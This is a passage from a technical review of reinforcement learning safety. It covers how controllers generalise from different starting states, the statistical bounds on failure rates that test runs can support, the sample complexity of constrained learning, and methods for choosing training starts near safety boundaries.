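The Walker2D controller scored 2,459 when trained and tested from narrow starts. When tested at a width of 0.3, it scored 74% less, while a controller trained at that width scored only 4% below the original 2,459. A little variety in the training starts therefore prevented most of the drop.

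HalfCheetah performed no worse when trained from narrow starts. Reda and colleagues attribute this to natural stability. After HalfCheetah or the four-legged Ant drops to the ground, it tends to settle without skilled control, so many different starts soon lead to similar states already familiar from training. An upright walker doesn't settle this way, because a small lean grows into a larger one.

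The explanation fits Ant less well. As expected of a stable body, Ant earned only slightly less reward when trained and tested on wide starts (3,139) than when trained and tested on narrow ones (3,422). But when tested on wide starts, the Ant trained on narrow starts earned only about half as much as the one trained on wide starts. Stability seems to have made wide starts easy to learn from without removing the need to train on them. Perhaps some starting poses settle into positions that never occur in training from narrow starts.

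Wide starts also slowed learning and lowered the final reward in most of these tasks. When training and testing used the same κ, Hopper's reward fell from 2,300 at κ = 0 to 529 at κ = 0.5. Reda and colleagues suggest that a controller learns more slowly early in training when its episodes come from unconnected parts of the state space. Some of the drop must come from the starts themselves, because an awkward pose lowers the reward however good the controller is. At κ = 1, some poses may make a fall unavoidable. Testing controllers trained on wide starts from narrow starts would show how much of the loss comes from worse learning.

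More variety in starting states does not always make learning harder. In *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026), researchers trained a robot arm to insert a rod into a hole from three kinds of starting state: reaching, stable grasp, and near the goal. When training included all three, the arm succeeded at least 96% of the time from each. When the researchers left out the near-goal starts, it never succeeded from the other two. Leaving out the reaching starts barely changed the success rates from the other two. Leaving out the stable-grasp starts cut average success to 64% from reaching starts and 81% from near-goal starts, because one of the three training runs collapsed.

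So the near-goal starts, presumably the easiest, made it possible to learn the other two. But these figures don't measure extrapolation, because they cover only the kinds of start each controller trained on.

### Few starts, many episodes

A training run can contain thousands of episodes but very few different starting states. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) separated the number of starting states from the number of episodes in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*. In a simulator, a random seed fixes the starting state, so a controller trained on five seeds sees only five starting states, however many episodes it runs. They varied the number of training seeds from 1 to 100 and tested each controller on 100 other seeds. The test states came from the same distribution as the training states, so the experiment measures how many starting states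 a controller needs from a given range, not how well it performs outside that range.

For Acrobot, a two-link pendulum with a motor only at the joint between the links, about 10 starts were enough to close the gap between training and test rewards. For Thrower, an arm that throws a ball into a box, about 5 were enough. A version of Thrower with five boxes, only one of which earned a reward, still had a gap at 100 starts. The seed also set the boxes' positions, so a "start" in these throwing tasks includes the goal as well as the arm's pose.

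The gap also depended on the form of the input. A CartPole controller showed no gap when it received four numbers for position and speed, but a clear one when it received images of the same scene.

Zhang and colleagues tested for memorisation by corrupting the reward. They divided the pole's angle into three bands and multiplied the reward in some bands by a different random number for each start. A controller trained from one start learned the corrupted reward, but one trained from 100 starts could not memorise all the corrupted rewards and learned the real task instead, unless the corruption covered every band. On the five-box Thrower, a controller trained from a single start at first performed slightly better in tests from other starts, then worse as training continued.

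They also tested Thrower outside its training range by multiplying the starting state by up to 100. The rewards are negative, and values closer to zero are better:

| Training starts | Ordinary test starts | Multiplied by 20 | Multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −101 | −101 | −110 |
| 5 | −53 | −54 | −65 |
| 10 | −54 | −57 | −71 |
| 100 | −50 | −50 | −59 |

Increasing the number of starting states from 1 to 5 improved the ordinary test score by 48 points, and the next 95 added only 3. Even 100 starting states did not prevent a loss at the largest multiplier.

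Zhang and colleagues also had the networks predict the next state, as methods that learn a model of the dynamics do. With this added task, having few starting states hurt generalisation more. Networks that had generalised well on a simple reaching task now showed a generalisation gap, and the gap on Thrower grew.

Many video games always begin in the same state. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt one game, Amidar, to start from situations that never occur in normal play. Amidar is similar to Pac-Man, and the player earns points by covering the lines of a grid while avoiding enemies. When the researchers moved the player's starting position, a fully trained controller mostly stood still and often failed to cover a single line segment before the episode ended. A controller trained on the new positions earned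 90% of the original controller's normal reward, so the new positions were not much harder to play from.

The network also predicted how much reward it would collect. In normal play, its errors were small and about as often too low as too high. In unfamiliar states, its predictions were always too high, so they would have misled an operator who relied on low predictions to warn of trouble.

Witty and colleagues trained one controller with 50 random actions at the beginning of each episode, and this nearly doubled its reward from the altered starting states. The controller improved even from states that are impossible in the normal game, which random actions can't reach. This fits the argument that exploration can help even from such states.

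*What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) reports a robot experiment that also shows that the number of runs is a poor guide to their variety. The experiment compared a controller trained by reinforcement learning from one human demonstration with a controller that imitated 50 human demonstrations. The imitation controller did better when the researchers shifted positions by 5 or 10 centimetres. The researchers then trained a third controller on 50 successful runs from the reinforcement-learning controller. It did worse under the shifts than the controller that had produced the runs. The 50 human demonstrations covered a broader region than the robot's 50 successful runs, which stayed close to the single demonstration.

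### What a reward score says about safety

These experiments measured reward, distance or success at the task. None of them counted how often a system entered an unsafe state, so any conclusion about safety is indirect.

A low score tells us more if a controller trained from the starting states used in the test scores much higher. In Walker2D, the narrowly trained controller scored 10 and the other scored 585, so the first failed from poses where a better controller could at least do something useful. But failing at the task is not always dangerous. The Amidar player stood still, and a factory arm that did the same would usually harm nobody, while a drone whose motors stopped would crash.

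A high reward does not establish that a controller is safe. HalfCheetah earned as much reward after training from a narrow range of starting states as from a wide one, but the proposed explanation is that it first falls to the ground and settles. If hitting the ground counts as unsafe, the equal rewards are not evidence of safety. König and colleagues could verify one CartPole controller for only 27 of the required 200 steps, although it earned nearly the maximum reward.

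Choosing the controller with the best training score may even favour a fragile one. In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) compared seven variants of one algorithm on five simulated robots, under three kinds of noise and altered dynamics, such as a different mass or friction. In 18 of the 20 combinations of robot and test condition, variants with higher training rewards tended to be less robust. Seven variants are a small sample, and they kept the initial-state distribution unchanged, so the study suggests only by analogy that high-scoring controllers may be fragile when starting states change.

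More recent studies vary the starting states used in testing. *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions* (2025) defines robustness as performance from a separate, broader distribution of starting states, but still measures performance by expected reward. *RoboRecover* (2026) tested six robot controllers on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Each succeeded at least 85% of the time from the standard starting states, but the best succeeded only 64% of the time from states in which an earlier run had gone off course. Fast-WAM, another of the six, dropped from 97% to 54%.

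*RoboRecover* kept the task, the instruction and the definition of success the same, so the difference comes from the new states. Some of these states may be harder, for example because an object has moved to an awkward place. The success rate is also the same whether a robot fails to pick up a glass or breaks it.

In some tasks, success does imply safety. *Curriculum-based Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Robust Stabilization of a Quadrotor* (2025) reports 30 test flights from varied positions, with starting tilts of up to 15 degrees and random speeds. The quadrotor reached its target in all 30, which would have been very unlikely after a crash.

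### Constraints that held only for the training patient

The clearest recent evidence about safety itself comes from simulated diabetes treatment. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested eight algorithms that try to maximise reward while keeping a measure of safety violations below a limit. The controllers recommended insulin doses and meals. The researchers trained separate controllers for three forms of diabetes treatment and three age groups, each controller on a single simulated patient. They then ran the controllers on patients not used in training.

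They required blood glucose to stay between 70 and 180 mg/dL for more than 80% of the time, and a clinical risk index to stay below 5. Seven of the eight algorithms met both requirements on average on the training patients, but all seven missed both on the unseen patients. Their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. For CPO, one of the established constrained methods, it fell from 87% to 77%, so time outside the range rose from about three hours a day to about five and a half. The eighth, PCPO, had already failed on its training patients, with glucose in range 37% of the time.

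This experiment changes more than the starting state. A new patient absorbs and responds to insulin differently, so the same dose in the same state has a different effect. The test episodes also lasted seven days instead of one, which gave errors more time to build up. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) treats changes in the initial-state distribution, the dynamics, the observations, the reward and the way the controller's actions are carried out as separate kinds of shift. In its grid-world experiments, the ranking of the algorithms depended on which of these changed. Robustness or failure under one kind of shift therefore does not establish the same result under another.

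A new patient is also, loosely, an unseen starting state. A patient's metabolism stays constant during an episode, so it could count as a part of the state that the controller can't observe. Training episodes with one patient never include states with another patient's metabolism. But the remedy differs from the one for a walker, because varying the same patient's starting glucose level more would not show how another patient responds to insulin.

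Kwon and colleagues then added a *safety filter*, a component that intervenes when a proposed action could lead to an unsafe state. The filter predicts the patient's glucose for each combination of the controller's most likely doses and the possible meal sizes. If a prediction drops below 80 mg/dL (10 above the clinical limit) or rises too high, the filter makes the controller less likely to choose that dose. If glucose is below 60, a fixed rule gives carbohydrates and blocks insulin. Between 60 and 80, the predictive check switches off, because small errors there led to repeated overcorrection.

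The filter can cope with new patients because its predictor adjusts to recent data from the patient at hand, while the controller's parameters stay fixed. The results varied widely:

| Treatment and algorithm | Time in range without filter | Time in range with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 with pump, CPO | 81.5% | 95.1% |
| Type 2 with pump, PPO-Lag | 78.8% | 93.0% |
| Type 1 with pump, CPO | 80.8% | 85.5% |
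| Type 1 with pump, CUP | 73.6% | 73.3% |
| Type 2 without pump, TRPO-Lag | 72.7% | 73.4% |

In the last row, glucose also fluctuated more with the filter than without it. PCPO stayed below 46% in all three treatment groups. The filter only reweights a controller's candidate actions, so it can't help much when those rarely include a good dose.

Kwon and colleagues prove a limited guarantee for the filter. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, the predictor never overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL during the prediction period. Then any action that passes the check keeps glucose at or above 70 mg/dL for that period with probability at least 1 − α. The assumption has to hold for the new patient, whose response is uncertain. The proof also does not cover every action the system takes, because the filter makes rejected actions less likely but does not rule them out.

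*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) likewise measures safety under new conditions. Its controllers were trained with three robots among three obstacles, or six in the three-dimensional tasks, and then tested with larger numbers on a map of the same size. The comparison methods failed to stay safe as the number of robots grew, while the paper's method, which builds the safety constraints into the control, remained safe. More robots in the same space make the task harder, so this experiment, too, changes more than the starting state. A direct test of starting states in the diabetes simulator would keep the training patient and the one-day episode, begin the day at glucose levels that training never used, and count the hours outside the safe range separately for each starting level.

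## What a number of episodes can show about safety

If every simulated day in that glucose test stayed within the safe range, the strength of the evidence for safety would depend on the number of days and on whether the controller was still changing. Learning systems use episodes in three ways. A training episode supplies data for changing the controller. An estimation episode runs the current controller to measure something the next update needs, such as the controller's expected cost. A test episode runs a finished controller, whose parameters no longer change.

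Many algorithms use the same episodes for training and estimation, but only test episodes are direct evidence about the controller that goes into use. A robot's last 5,000 training episodes, even if none had an accident, came from many slightly different controllers, and the final controller may never have run.

### Test runs without a failure

Take a fixed controller that fails in any given run with an unknown probability p. If the runs are independent, the probability that N runs in a row go well is (1 − p)ᴺ. A controller with p = 1% gets through 299 runs without a failure only about 5% of the time, so a clean record of 299 runs is good evidence that p is lower than that. To find the limit for any other N, set (1 − p)ᴺ equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

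p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists how many runs without a failure are needed to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below a given level: 29 for 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs. If the 30 successful quadrotor flights in the previous section are treated as independent, they show only that the failure rate is below about 9.5%, at the same confidence level.

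The 95% means that, whatever the true failure rate is, the calculated limit will be too low in at most 5% of such tests. It does not mean that this particular controller's failure rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit, since that chance also depends on how good such controllers usually are.

The runs also have to be independent. Suppose the simulator has no random disturbances and the 299 runs consist of 30 starting states, each repeated about ten times. Every repeat gives the same result as the first run from that state, so the test provides only as much evidence as 30 runs, and the limit rises from 1% to 9.5%.

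### When some runs fail

A test with failures can still give a useful limit. The Clopper–Pearson method finds the value of p at which k or fewer failures in N runs would have a probability of only 5%:

Σ C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i = 0, 1, …, k

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the N runs fail. With k = 0, only the term (1 − p)ᴺ remains, which is the formula for a clean record. Each failure raises the number of runs needed:

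| Failure rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Runs with no failure | Runs with one failure | Runs with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The tester has to choose N in advance. Adding runs after each failure until the limit looks acceptable raises the error rate above 5%. If an engineer repairs the controller after a failure, the count starts again from zero, because the earlier runs tested a different controller.

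GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) used the method in *CORE-RL* on controllers that a customer can run but not inspect. They tested controllers from four learning algorithms on three simulated robot tasks, with 10,000 episodes per setting and a new random start for each episode. One controller for a four-legged robot had no safety failures, which put an upper limit of 0.04% on its failure rate. That limit applies only to episodes with a total cost above 100, the study's definition of a safety failure, so an episode with a cost of 90 did not count.

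### Designing and testing with the same samples

The formulas so far assume that nobody used the test runs to choose the controller. If twenty controllers each fail in 1% of runs, the chance that at least one completes 299 runs without failure is about 64%, and an engineer who reports only that one would claim a failure rate below 1%. One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error among the twenty tests, so that each controller needs 597 runs without failure. GS and colleagues used the same correction when they tested each controller under several levels of noise.

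The *scenario approach* deals with a design that engineers fit directly to the samples. As O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025) explain in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, it takes m random samples of whatever is uncertain, such as the starting state, and finds the best design that satisfies the constraint in every sample. The theory then limits ε, the probability that the design violates the constraint in a new sample. If the design has d adjustable numbers and the engineers discard r awkward samples by a prescribed procedure, the probability that the true violation rate exceeds ε is at most:

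Σ C(m, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᵐ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, r + d − 1

This is the Clopper–Pearson sum with r + d − 1 in place of the number of failures. Tuning five numbers on the samples therefore weakens the evidence as much as four failures in a fresh test would, and bringing the bound on the failure probability below 1% takes 913 samples instead of 299. Discarding samples weakens the evidence in a similar way. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026), a follow-up, interprets discarded samples as exceptions that the guarantee allows for.

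The theorem requires a convex design problem, which roughly means that a blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and even if it were, a network with 10,000 parameters would need just over a million samples for the 1% limit. Testing the finished network on new starting states takes only 299 runs without a failure, whatever the number of parameters. This is a strong practical reason to keep some starting states out of training.

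*SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) derives the clean-record formula from the scenario approach. Each run gets a score that is negative if the run fails. The only adjustable number is a threshold, set at the lowest score in the N runs, so d = 1. The same reasoning applies to near misses. If a cart never came closer than 0.8 metres to the wall in 299 runs, then at 95% confidence it will come closer than that in fewer than 1% of future runs.

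### A limit for the next run

*Conformal prediction* uses test runs of a finished controller to bound how bad its next run is likely to be. The tester chooses a score that is higher for worse runs, such as a patient's peak glucose, and records it for m test runs. O'Sullivan and colleagues state the standard result that, if q is (1 − δ)(m + 1) rounded up, the probability that the next run's score exceeds the q-th lowest test score is at most δ.

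With 99 test runs and δ = 5%, q is 95, so the next patient has at most a 5% chance of a higher peak than the 95th in the list. If the next run comes from the same distribution as the test runs, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The bound requires no other assumptions about the controller or the patients.

The probability is taken over both the test set and the next run, so the guarantee averages over lucky and unlucky sets of test runs. With δ = 1%, q is 99, so the next run has at most a 1% chance of being worse than all 99 test runs. The clean-record formula gives a weaker bound of 3% for the same 99 runs, because it has to hold with 95% confidence for the particular set the tester drew. O'Sullivan and colleagues show that both kinds of guarantee follow from the same scenario theory, the first from the average violation probability and the second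 from its full distribution.

### Starts that the test left out

All these limits apply to new runs from the distribution that the tester sampled. Suppose a controller has passed 299 test runs, but 5% of the runs in actual use begin in a region that the test never sampled. The limit for the whole is then:

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.95%

More test runs from the old distribution can reduce the first term but not the second. Even after a million clean runs, the limit would be just over 5%.

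If the test sampled a region too rarely, a weaker limit still holds, by a theorem of Cloete and colleagues. If no starting state is more than α₀ times as likely in use as in the test, the failure probability in use is at most α₀ times the tested limit. For example, when high-speed starts make up 1% of the test and 10% of use, α₀ is 10 and a tested limit of 1% becomes 10%. If the test has no starts in a region that occurs in use, no finite α₀ exists. α₀ is like the mismatch coefficient of Agarwal and colleagues, but it applies to testing instead of training.

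Changes in the sensors and motors can matter just as much. GS and colleagues tested a controller that steers a small robot to a goal, and it failed in 2.9% of 10,000 ordinary episodes. When they added random noise to its sensor readings and actions, it failed in 68%. These figures combine task failures with safety failures, but the two don't always rise together. On a similar task with a car, sensor noise raised one controller's task failures from zero to 70%, while its safety failures fell from 19.5% to 14.6%.

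Test runs also can't show what happens after they end. In the two-reactor example, the untrained reactor became unsafe only at step 25, so any number of 20-step tests from the same start would find no failures. Combining the results of short runs doesn't solve the problem. If a robot fails in at most 0.1% of one-minute runs, adding up the risk over an eight-hour shift gives an upper bound of 48% on the chance of failure. Even that figure assumes that each minute begins like a test run, but each minute after the first begins wherever the previous one ended.

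A limit on the failure rate also does not show where the failures are. If each state variable is divided into ten ranges, a cart-pole, with four variables, has 10⁴ cells, and a quadcopter, with twelve, has 10¹². At a thousand simulated runs per second, one run from every cell takes ten seconds for the cart-pole and about 32 years for the quadcopter. The clean-record formula requires 299 runs for both, since it only concerns the share of runs that fail. If runs are equally likely to start in any of the quadcopter's cells, a failure rate just under 1% could mean that every run from almost ten billion cells crashes. Unlike random testing, a formal proof can cover every start in a set.

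### How many training episodes are enough

The *sample complexity* of a learning algorithm is the number of training episodes it needs before its controller is nearly the best possible and nearly meets the constraints. HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020) worked this out for constrained Markov decision processes with a finite number of states in *Learning with Safety Constraints*.

Their algorithm counts how often each action has led from one state to another and calculates the range of dynamics that fits the counts. It then looks for the controller with the highest reward that meets the constraints under at least one set of dynamics in this range. It runs that controller for an episode, updates the counts and repeats. With probability at least 1 − δ, all but a limited number of episodes use a controller whose expected reward is within ε of the best and whose expected costs exceed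 their limits by at most ε. The number of exceptions is:

Õ( (S² A H² / ε²) × log((N + 1)/δ) )

S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps per episode. N is the number of constraints here, not the number of episodes. Õ means the formula leaves out constant factors and some logarithms.

Doubling the number of states or halving the permitted error makes the bound four times as large. The number of constraints has little effect by comparison, since going from one constraint to a hundred only about doubles the bound when δ = 5%.

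The paper also analyses learning with a simulator that can try any action in any state, and its sample formula for this case includes the constants. For a 5 × 5 grid with four actions, ten steps per episode, one constraint, ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the formula gives about 860 billion samples. Because the proof has to cover the worst possible problem of that size, the formula is useful for showing how difficulty grows but unsuitable for planning how many samples to collect.

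The theorem is a weak safety guarantee in several ways. It covers only one starting state, which every episode shares, and it limits only the expected cost. The algorithm also allows any controller that would be safe under the most favourable dynamics that fit the data, so early in training it might allow almost any controller. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues warn that the system could spend a small part of its time in harmful states, which in a power grid might trip the breakers.

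*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) proves that Õ(S A H³/ε²) episodes are enough if the final controller may exceed the cost limit by ε. This bound grows with S, where the earlier one grew with S², and it matches the minimum for problems with no constraint. The powers of H are not directly comparable with those from 2020, because Liu and colleagues let the dynamics change from one time step to the next.

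Removing the last small violation takes many more episodes. Liu and colleagues need Õ(S A H⁵/(ε² ζ²)) episodes to learn a final controller that does not exceed the limit. The Slater constant ζ is the gap between the cost limit and the expected cost of the safest possible controller. With ten steps per episode, the bound is 100 times as large as for the relaxed version when ζ = 1, and 10,000 times as large when ζ = 0.1. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) had already proved, for learning with a simulator, that no algorithm can avoid this dependence on ζ, so the problem is hardest when even the safest controller barely meets the limit.

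In these results, "zero violation" can still allow dangerous episodes. Liu and colleagues' algorithm returns a mixture of all the controllers it used in training, which can be run by drawing one at random for each episode. Some episodes would then use a crude early controller, and the expected cost stays within the limit only because more cautious controllers compensate. Their measure of violations during training also lets careful episodes offset dangerous ones, because it adds up the amounts by which costs are above or below the limit.

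*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does not let later episodes cancel earlier violations. Its algorithm may use unsafe controllers during an initial estimation phase. With high probability, every controller after that meets the constraints, so the total violation stops growing however long training continues. This is a strong result for a simulated robot, but a real robot may break during the initial phase.

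### Episodes per update

An algorithm can reduce violations during training by measuring the current controller more carefully before each change. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) presents a method that should have a safe controller whenever somebody stops it. Before each update, the algorithm runs the current controller for N episodes to estimate its expected cost and how changing its parameters would affect both cost and reward. It then moves the parameters towards higher reward, but only as far as the estimated cost allows.

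A step that looks safe may be unsafe if the estimates are wrong. Their typical error shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of episodes, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. Mestres and colleagues prove that the next controller is safe with probability at least 1 − 2δ if N is large enough, and they give a formula for how large N must be. The required number grows quickly as the controller approaches the cost limit, where even a small error can put it over. Each update also adds risk. By a simple calculation, being 95% sure that 1,500 updates in a row are all safe requires a failure probability of only about 0.003% per update.

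In simulated navigation around five obstacles, fewer than 0.4% of the method's controllers during training were unsafe with N = 10 episodes per update, and none were with N = 400. If training lasts 1,500 updates, as in the main experiment with a simple point robot, these settings require 15,000 and 600,000 episodes. In the main experiment, 99.96% of the controllers were safe with N = 100, compared with 99.88% for CPO. For a standard method that adjusts a penalty on the cost as it learns, the figure was 27% or 85%, depending on the initial penalty.

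These percentages count a controller as safe if its estimated expected cost was within the limit. Mestres and colleagues chose the cost so that meeting the limit also guarantees a minimum probability of a collision-free run, at least when later steps count as much as earlier ones. For the main experiment, with 50 steps per run, their formula gives a guaranteed probability of only 50%. For their second, car-like robot, it gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. The actual collision rates may have been much lower, but the experiment did not measure them. The theory also assumes that the first controller is safe or nearly safe. For the point robot, Mestres and colleagues built one by hand that pushes the robot away from the obstacles.

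### A limit before the new controller runs

Testing a controller on real hardware means running it before anyone knows whether it is dangerous. The SPoRt method of Cloete and colleagues calculates a limit on the risk in advance. It starts with a base controller that has already passed a test and restricts how far a new controller may depart from it.

Both controllers choose their actions at random from a probability distribution that depends on the state. Suppose that in every state the new controller makes no action more than α times as likely as the base controller does. Any particular sequence of T actions and states is then at most αᵀ times as likely as before. This applies to the sequences that end in failure too, so:

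failure probability of the new controller ≤ ε × αᵀ

Here ε is the tested limit for the base controller. If a learning algorithm produces a controller that breaks the restriction, SPoRt replaces it at each step with the closest controller that satisfies the restriction. The limit can therefore cover the training episodes as well as the finished controller, as long as the dynamics and the initial-state distribution stay the same. But it applies to each episode separately, so with a limit of 10%, a thousand training episodes could still include about a hundred failures.

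Cloete and colleagues tried this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal within 21 steps without entering a hazard. About 10,000 runs of the base controller gave ε = 0.9% with 99.99999% confidence. The limit grows quickly with α, from 2.5% at α = 1.05 to about 10% at 1.12 and almost 100% at 1.25. In a task of 100 steps with the same ε, even α = 1.05 would give a useless limit.

They then ran each new controller for 1,000 episodes and calculated Clopper–Pearson limits from the observed failures. These limits stayed at about 2.5% for α from 1 to 1.25. Part of that 2.5% comes from the small number of episodes, since even 1,000 episodes without a failure would give a limit of 1.6% at the confidence used for the base controller. The advance calculation is so pessimistic because it assumes that every change the restriction permits makes failure more likely.

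The observed limit was still about 2.5% at α = 100 for a controller that had learned with the restriction in place. A controller that had learned to drive straight at the goal, ignoring the hazard, became much more dangerous as α rose, and at α = 100 its average path crossed the hazard. The formula gives the same result for both controllers because it depends only on α.

The restriction also allows little improvement. With the limit at 10%, the average successful run became only 2.1% shorter, compared with 14% for the restricted learner at α = 100. The method needs a reasonably safe controller to start with. Cloete and colleagues produced theirs by ordinary training in simulation, during which several violations occurred. For a real robot, they suggest training the initial controller in a simulator or with a safety harness, then testing it on the hardware.

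## Choosing starting states to make the controller safer

Anyone who trains a controller in a simulator can choose where each episode begins. Episodes usually start at random from a wide range of states, but the controller learns little about safety from most of them. Suppose the cart from the first section starts at a random distance of up to 20 metres from the wall and a random speed of up to 4 m/s. About 7% of these starts are not viable, because the cart crashes even under full braking. In another 2.5%, full braking stops the cart with less than half a metre to spare. This second group shows most clearly how late the cart can brake.

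### Starts on the edge of a safety envelope

Cao, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-model-guided Worst-case Sampling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, find such starts with an approximate model. They describe the system by linear equations plus an unknown error, and place a *safety envelope* inside the allowed states:

sᵀ P s ≤ 1

The matrix P sets the envelope's shape, which is an ellipse for two state variables and an ellipsoid for more. Cao and colleagues calculate P together with a simple fixed controller. If the linear model were exact, this controller alone would keep the system inside the envelope forever. Because the model is not exact, they add a correction, learned by a neural network, to the fixed controller's action. The reward is higher when the next state has a lower value of sᵀPs, meaning it lies deeper inside the envelope.

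They define the worst cases as the states exactly on the edge, where sᵀPs = 1 and a small disturbance can push the system out. The algorithm for sampling them has four steps:

1. Rotate the coordinates to line up with the axes of the ellipsoid.
2. Rescale each axis so that the ellipsoid becomes a sphere.
3. Choose points on the sphere from a grid of angles, and convert them back into states.
4. Run one training episode from each point, and go through the whole list again as often as desired.

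A cart-pole has four state variables, so three angles fix a point on the edge. A coarse grid with five values per angle gives 85 starts, and two passes through the list make 170 episodes. For comparison, Cao and colleagues drew random starts from the smallest box around the envelope, with pole angles of up to 0.8 radians (46 degrees) and angular speeds of up to 4.5 radians per second. They counted a training episode as failed if the cart or the pole went beyond its limit. In one version of the experiment, such a failure also ended the episode:

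| Training episodes | Failures from edge starts | Failures from random starts | Edge starts, no early ending | Random starts, no early ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 29 | 9 | 15 |
| 80 | 3 | 74 | 0 | 46 |
| 170 | 1 | 154 | 0 | 85 |

The difference between 1 failure and 154 is weaker evidence about learning than it seems. In four dimensions, an ellipsoid fills at most 31% of the box around it, so most of the random starts were outside the envelope, and many were physically impossible to save. For example, a pole leaning at 0.79 radians and falling outwards at 4.5 radians per second passes the limit about two thousandths of a second later. Cao and colleagues identify such starts as the root cause of the difference.

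They can't be the only cause, though. When episodes weren't ended early, 85 of the 170 from random starts stayed within the limits, so at least about half of these starts were savable. A comparison with random starts inside the envelope would show how much the edge itself contributes, but the study doesn't include one.

These failures all happened during training, but Cao and colleagues also tested the finished controllers with random friction added. The controller trained from edge starts kept the cart-pole inside the envelope, while the one trained from random starts was safe in a much smaller region. The smaller grids also produced safe controllers, which Cao and colleagues attribute partly to guidance from the fixed controller.

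An experiment with a simulated quadrotor suggests that this guidance matters a great deal. After 400 episodes from edge starts, the combined controller stayed inside the envelope from almost all the tested starts. Cao and colleagues also trained a purely data-driven controller, which had no fixed part and used a different reward, for 400 episodes from edge starts. They found no start from which it stayed inside the envelope. More training might have helped, but a controller that has learned little and starts every episode on the edge mostly collects examples of failure.

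Edge states are more useful to a learner that receives the correct action for each of them. Cosner, Yue and Ames (2022), in *End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions*, trained neural networks to copy an expert controller from camera images. The expert relies on a *control barrier function* h, which is non-negative on a chosen safe set and limits how fast the system may approach the edge:

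dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The function α is zero at h = 0, so on the edge the expert must not let h decrease. In the basic version of the method, the training data consist only of edge states and the expert's actions there. A system that moves continuously can leave the set only by crossing its edge, so a controller that acts correctly near the edge keeps the system inside, whatever it does in the middle.

The copy will not be perfect, so the theorem guarantees a slightly larger set. Let M be the largest copying error on the training states, r the greatest distance from a state near the edge to the nearest training state, and L the rate at which the network's action can change with the state. The action is then wrong by at most Lr + M. If α(h) = h and the expert has a large enough safety margin, the system always satisfies:

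h ≥ −(Lr + M)² / (2φ)

Here φ is one of the settings for the expert's margin. With φ = 2 and a total error of 0.2, h never falls below −0.01. Halving the error reduces how far h can fall below zero to a quarter of that, or 0.0025.

Cosner and colleagues tested an inverted pendulum for one second and a car on a track for three seconds, each from a grid of starting states. Both systems stayed inside the original safe set from every starting state. For the car, the expert's margins were probably much smaller than the theorem requires, so its safety was shown by experiment rather than proved. The method samples states for the expert to label rather than states from which to start episodes. A reinforcement learner has to discover the right action at the edge of the safe set by itself, which the purely data-driven quadrotor controller failed to do.

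### Telling hard starts from impossible ones

Edge sampling needs a model accurate enough to compute the envelope of viable states. Without one, we don't know in advance which starts are viable, and a search for the hardest starts can pick ones where every controller fails. Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car driving at high speed in an extreme snowstorm. Every controller crashes there, so an algorithm that always trains on the worst case would learn nothing, not even how to drive in good weather.

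Their method learns which starts are viable while it trains the controller. It relies on an asymmetry. If the dynamics contain no randomness, a single safe episode shows that its start can be survived, at least for the length of the episode. A failed episode shows very little, because a better controller might have succeeded. So and colleagues therefore keep a list of every start that some version of the controller has survived, and train a classifier to estimate this value for each start s:

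(α L(s) + (1 − α) E(s) p(s)) / (α L(s) + (1 − α) E(s))

L(s) is how common the start s is in the list, E(s) is how common it is in the current episodes, and p(s) is the current controller's chance of surviving from it. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the list counts. For a start that no controller has survived, L(s) and p(s) are both zero, so the value is zero. If an earlier controller survived a start but the current one always fails from it, the value is 0.5 when α = 0.5 and L(s) = E(s), so a cut-off below 0.5 still marks the start as viable.

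The starting states for training episodes then come from three sources. Some are drawn from the ordinary distribution. Others are states that the classifier does not yet label as viable, which are included for exploration. The rest are viable states from which the current controller is likely to fail, which are included for practice.

In one task, a hopping robot could fall through a small gap between two platforms. The robot soon learned to stay safe on flat ground. The new method eventually placed a third of its starts at the gap, more than the older methods did, and the controller learned to recover there. Across the simulated tasks, the new method covered over 50% more of the challenging starts than the best existing method. Without exploration it covered far fewer, and without rehearsal the training became unstable.

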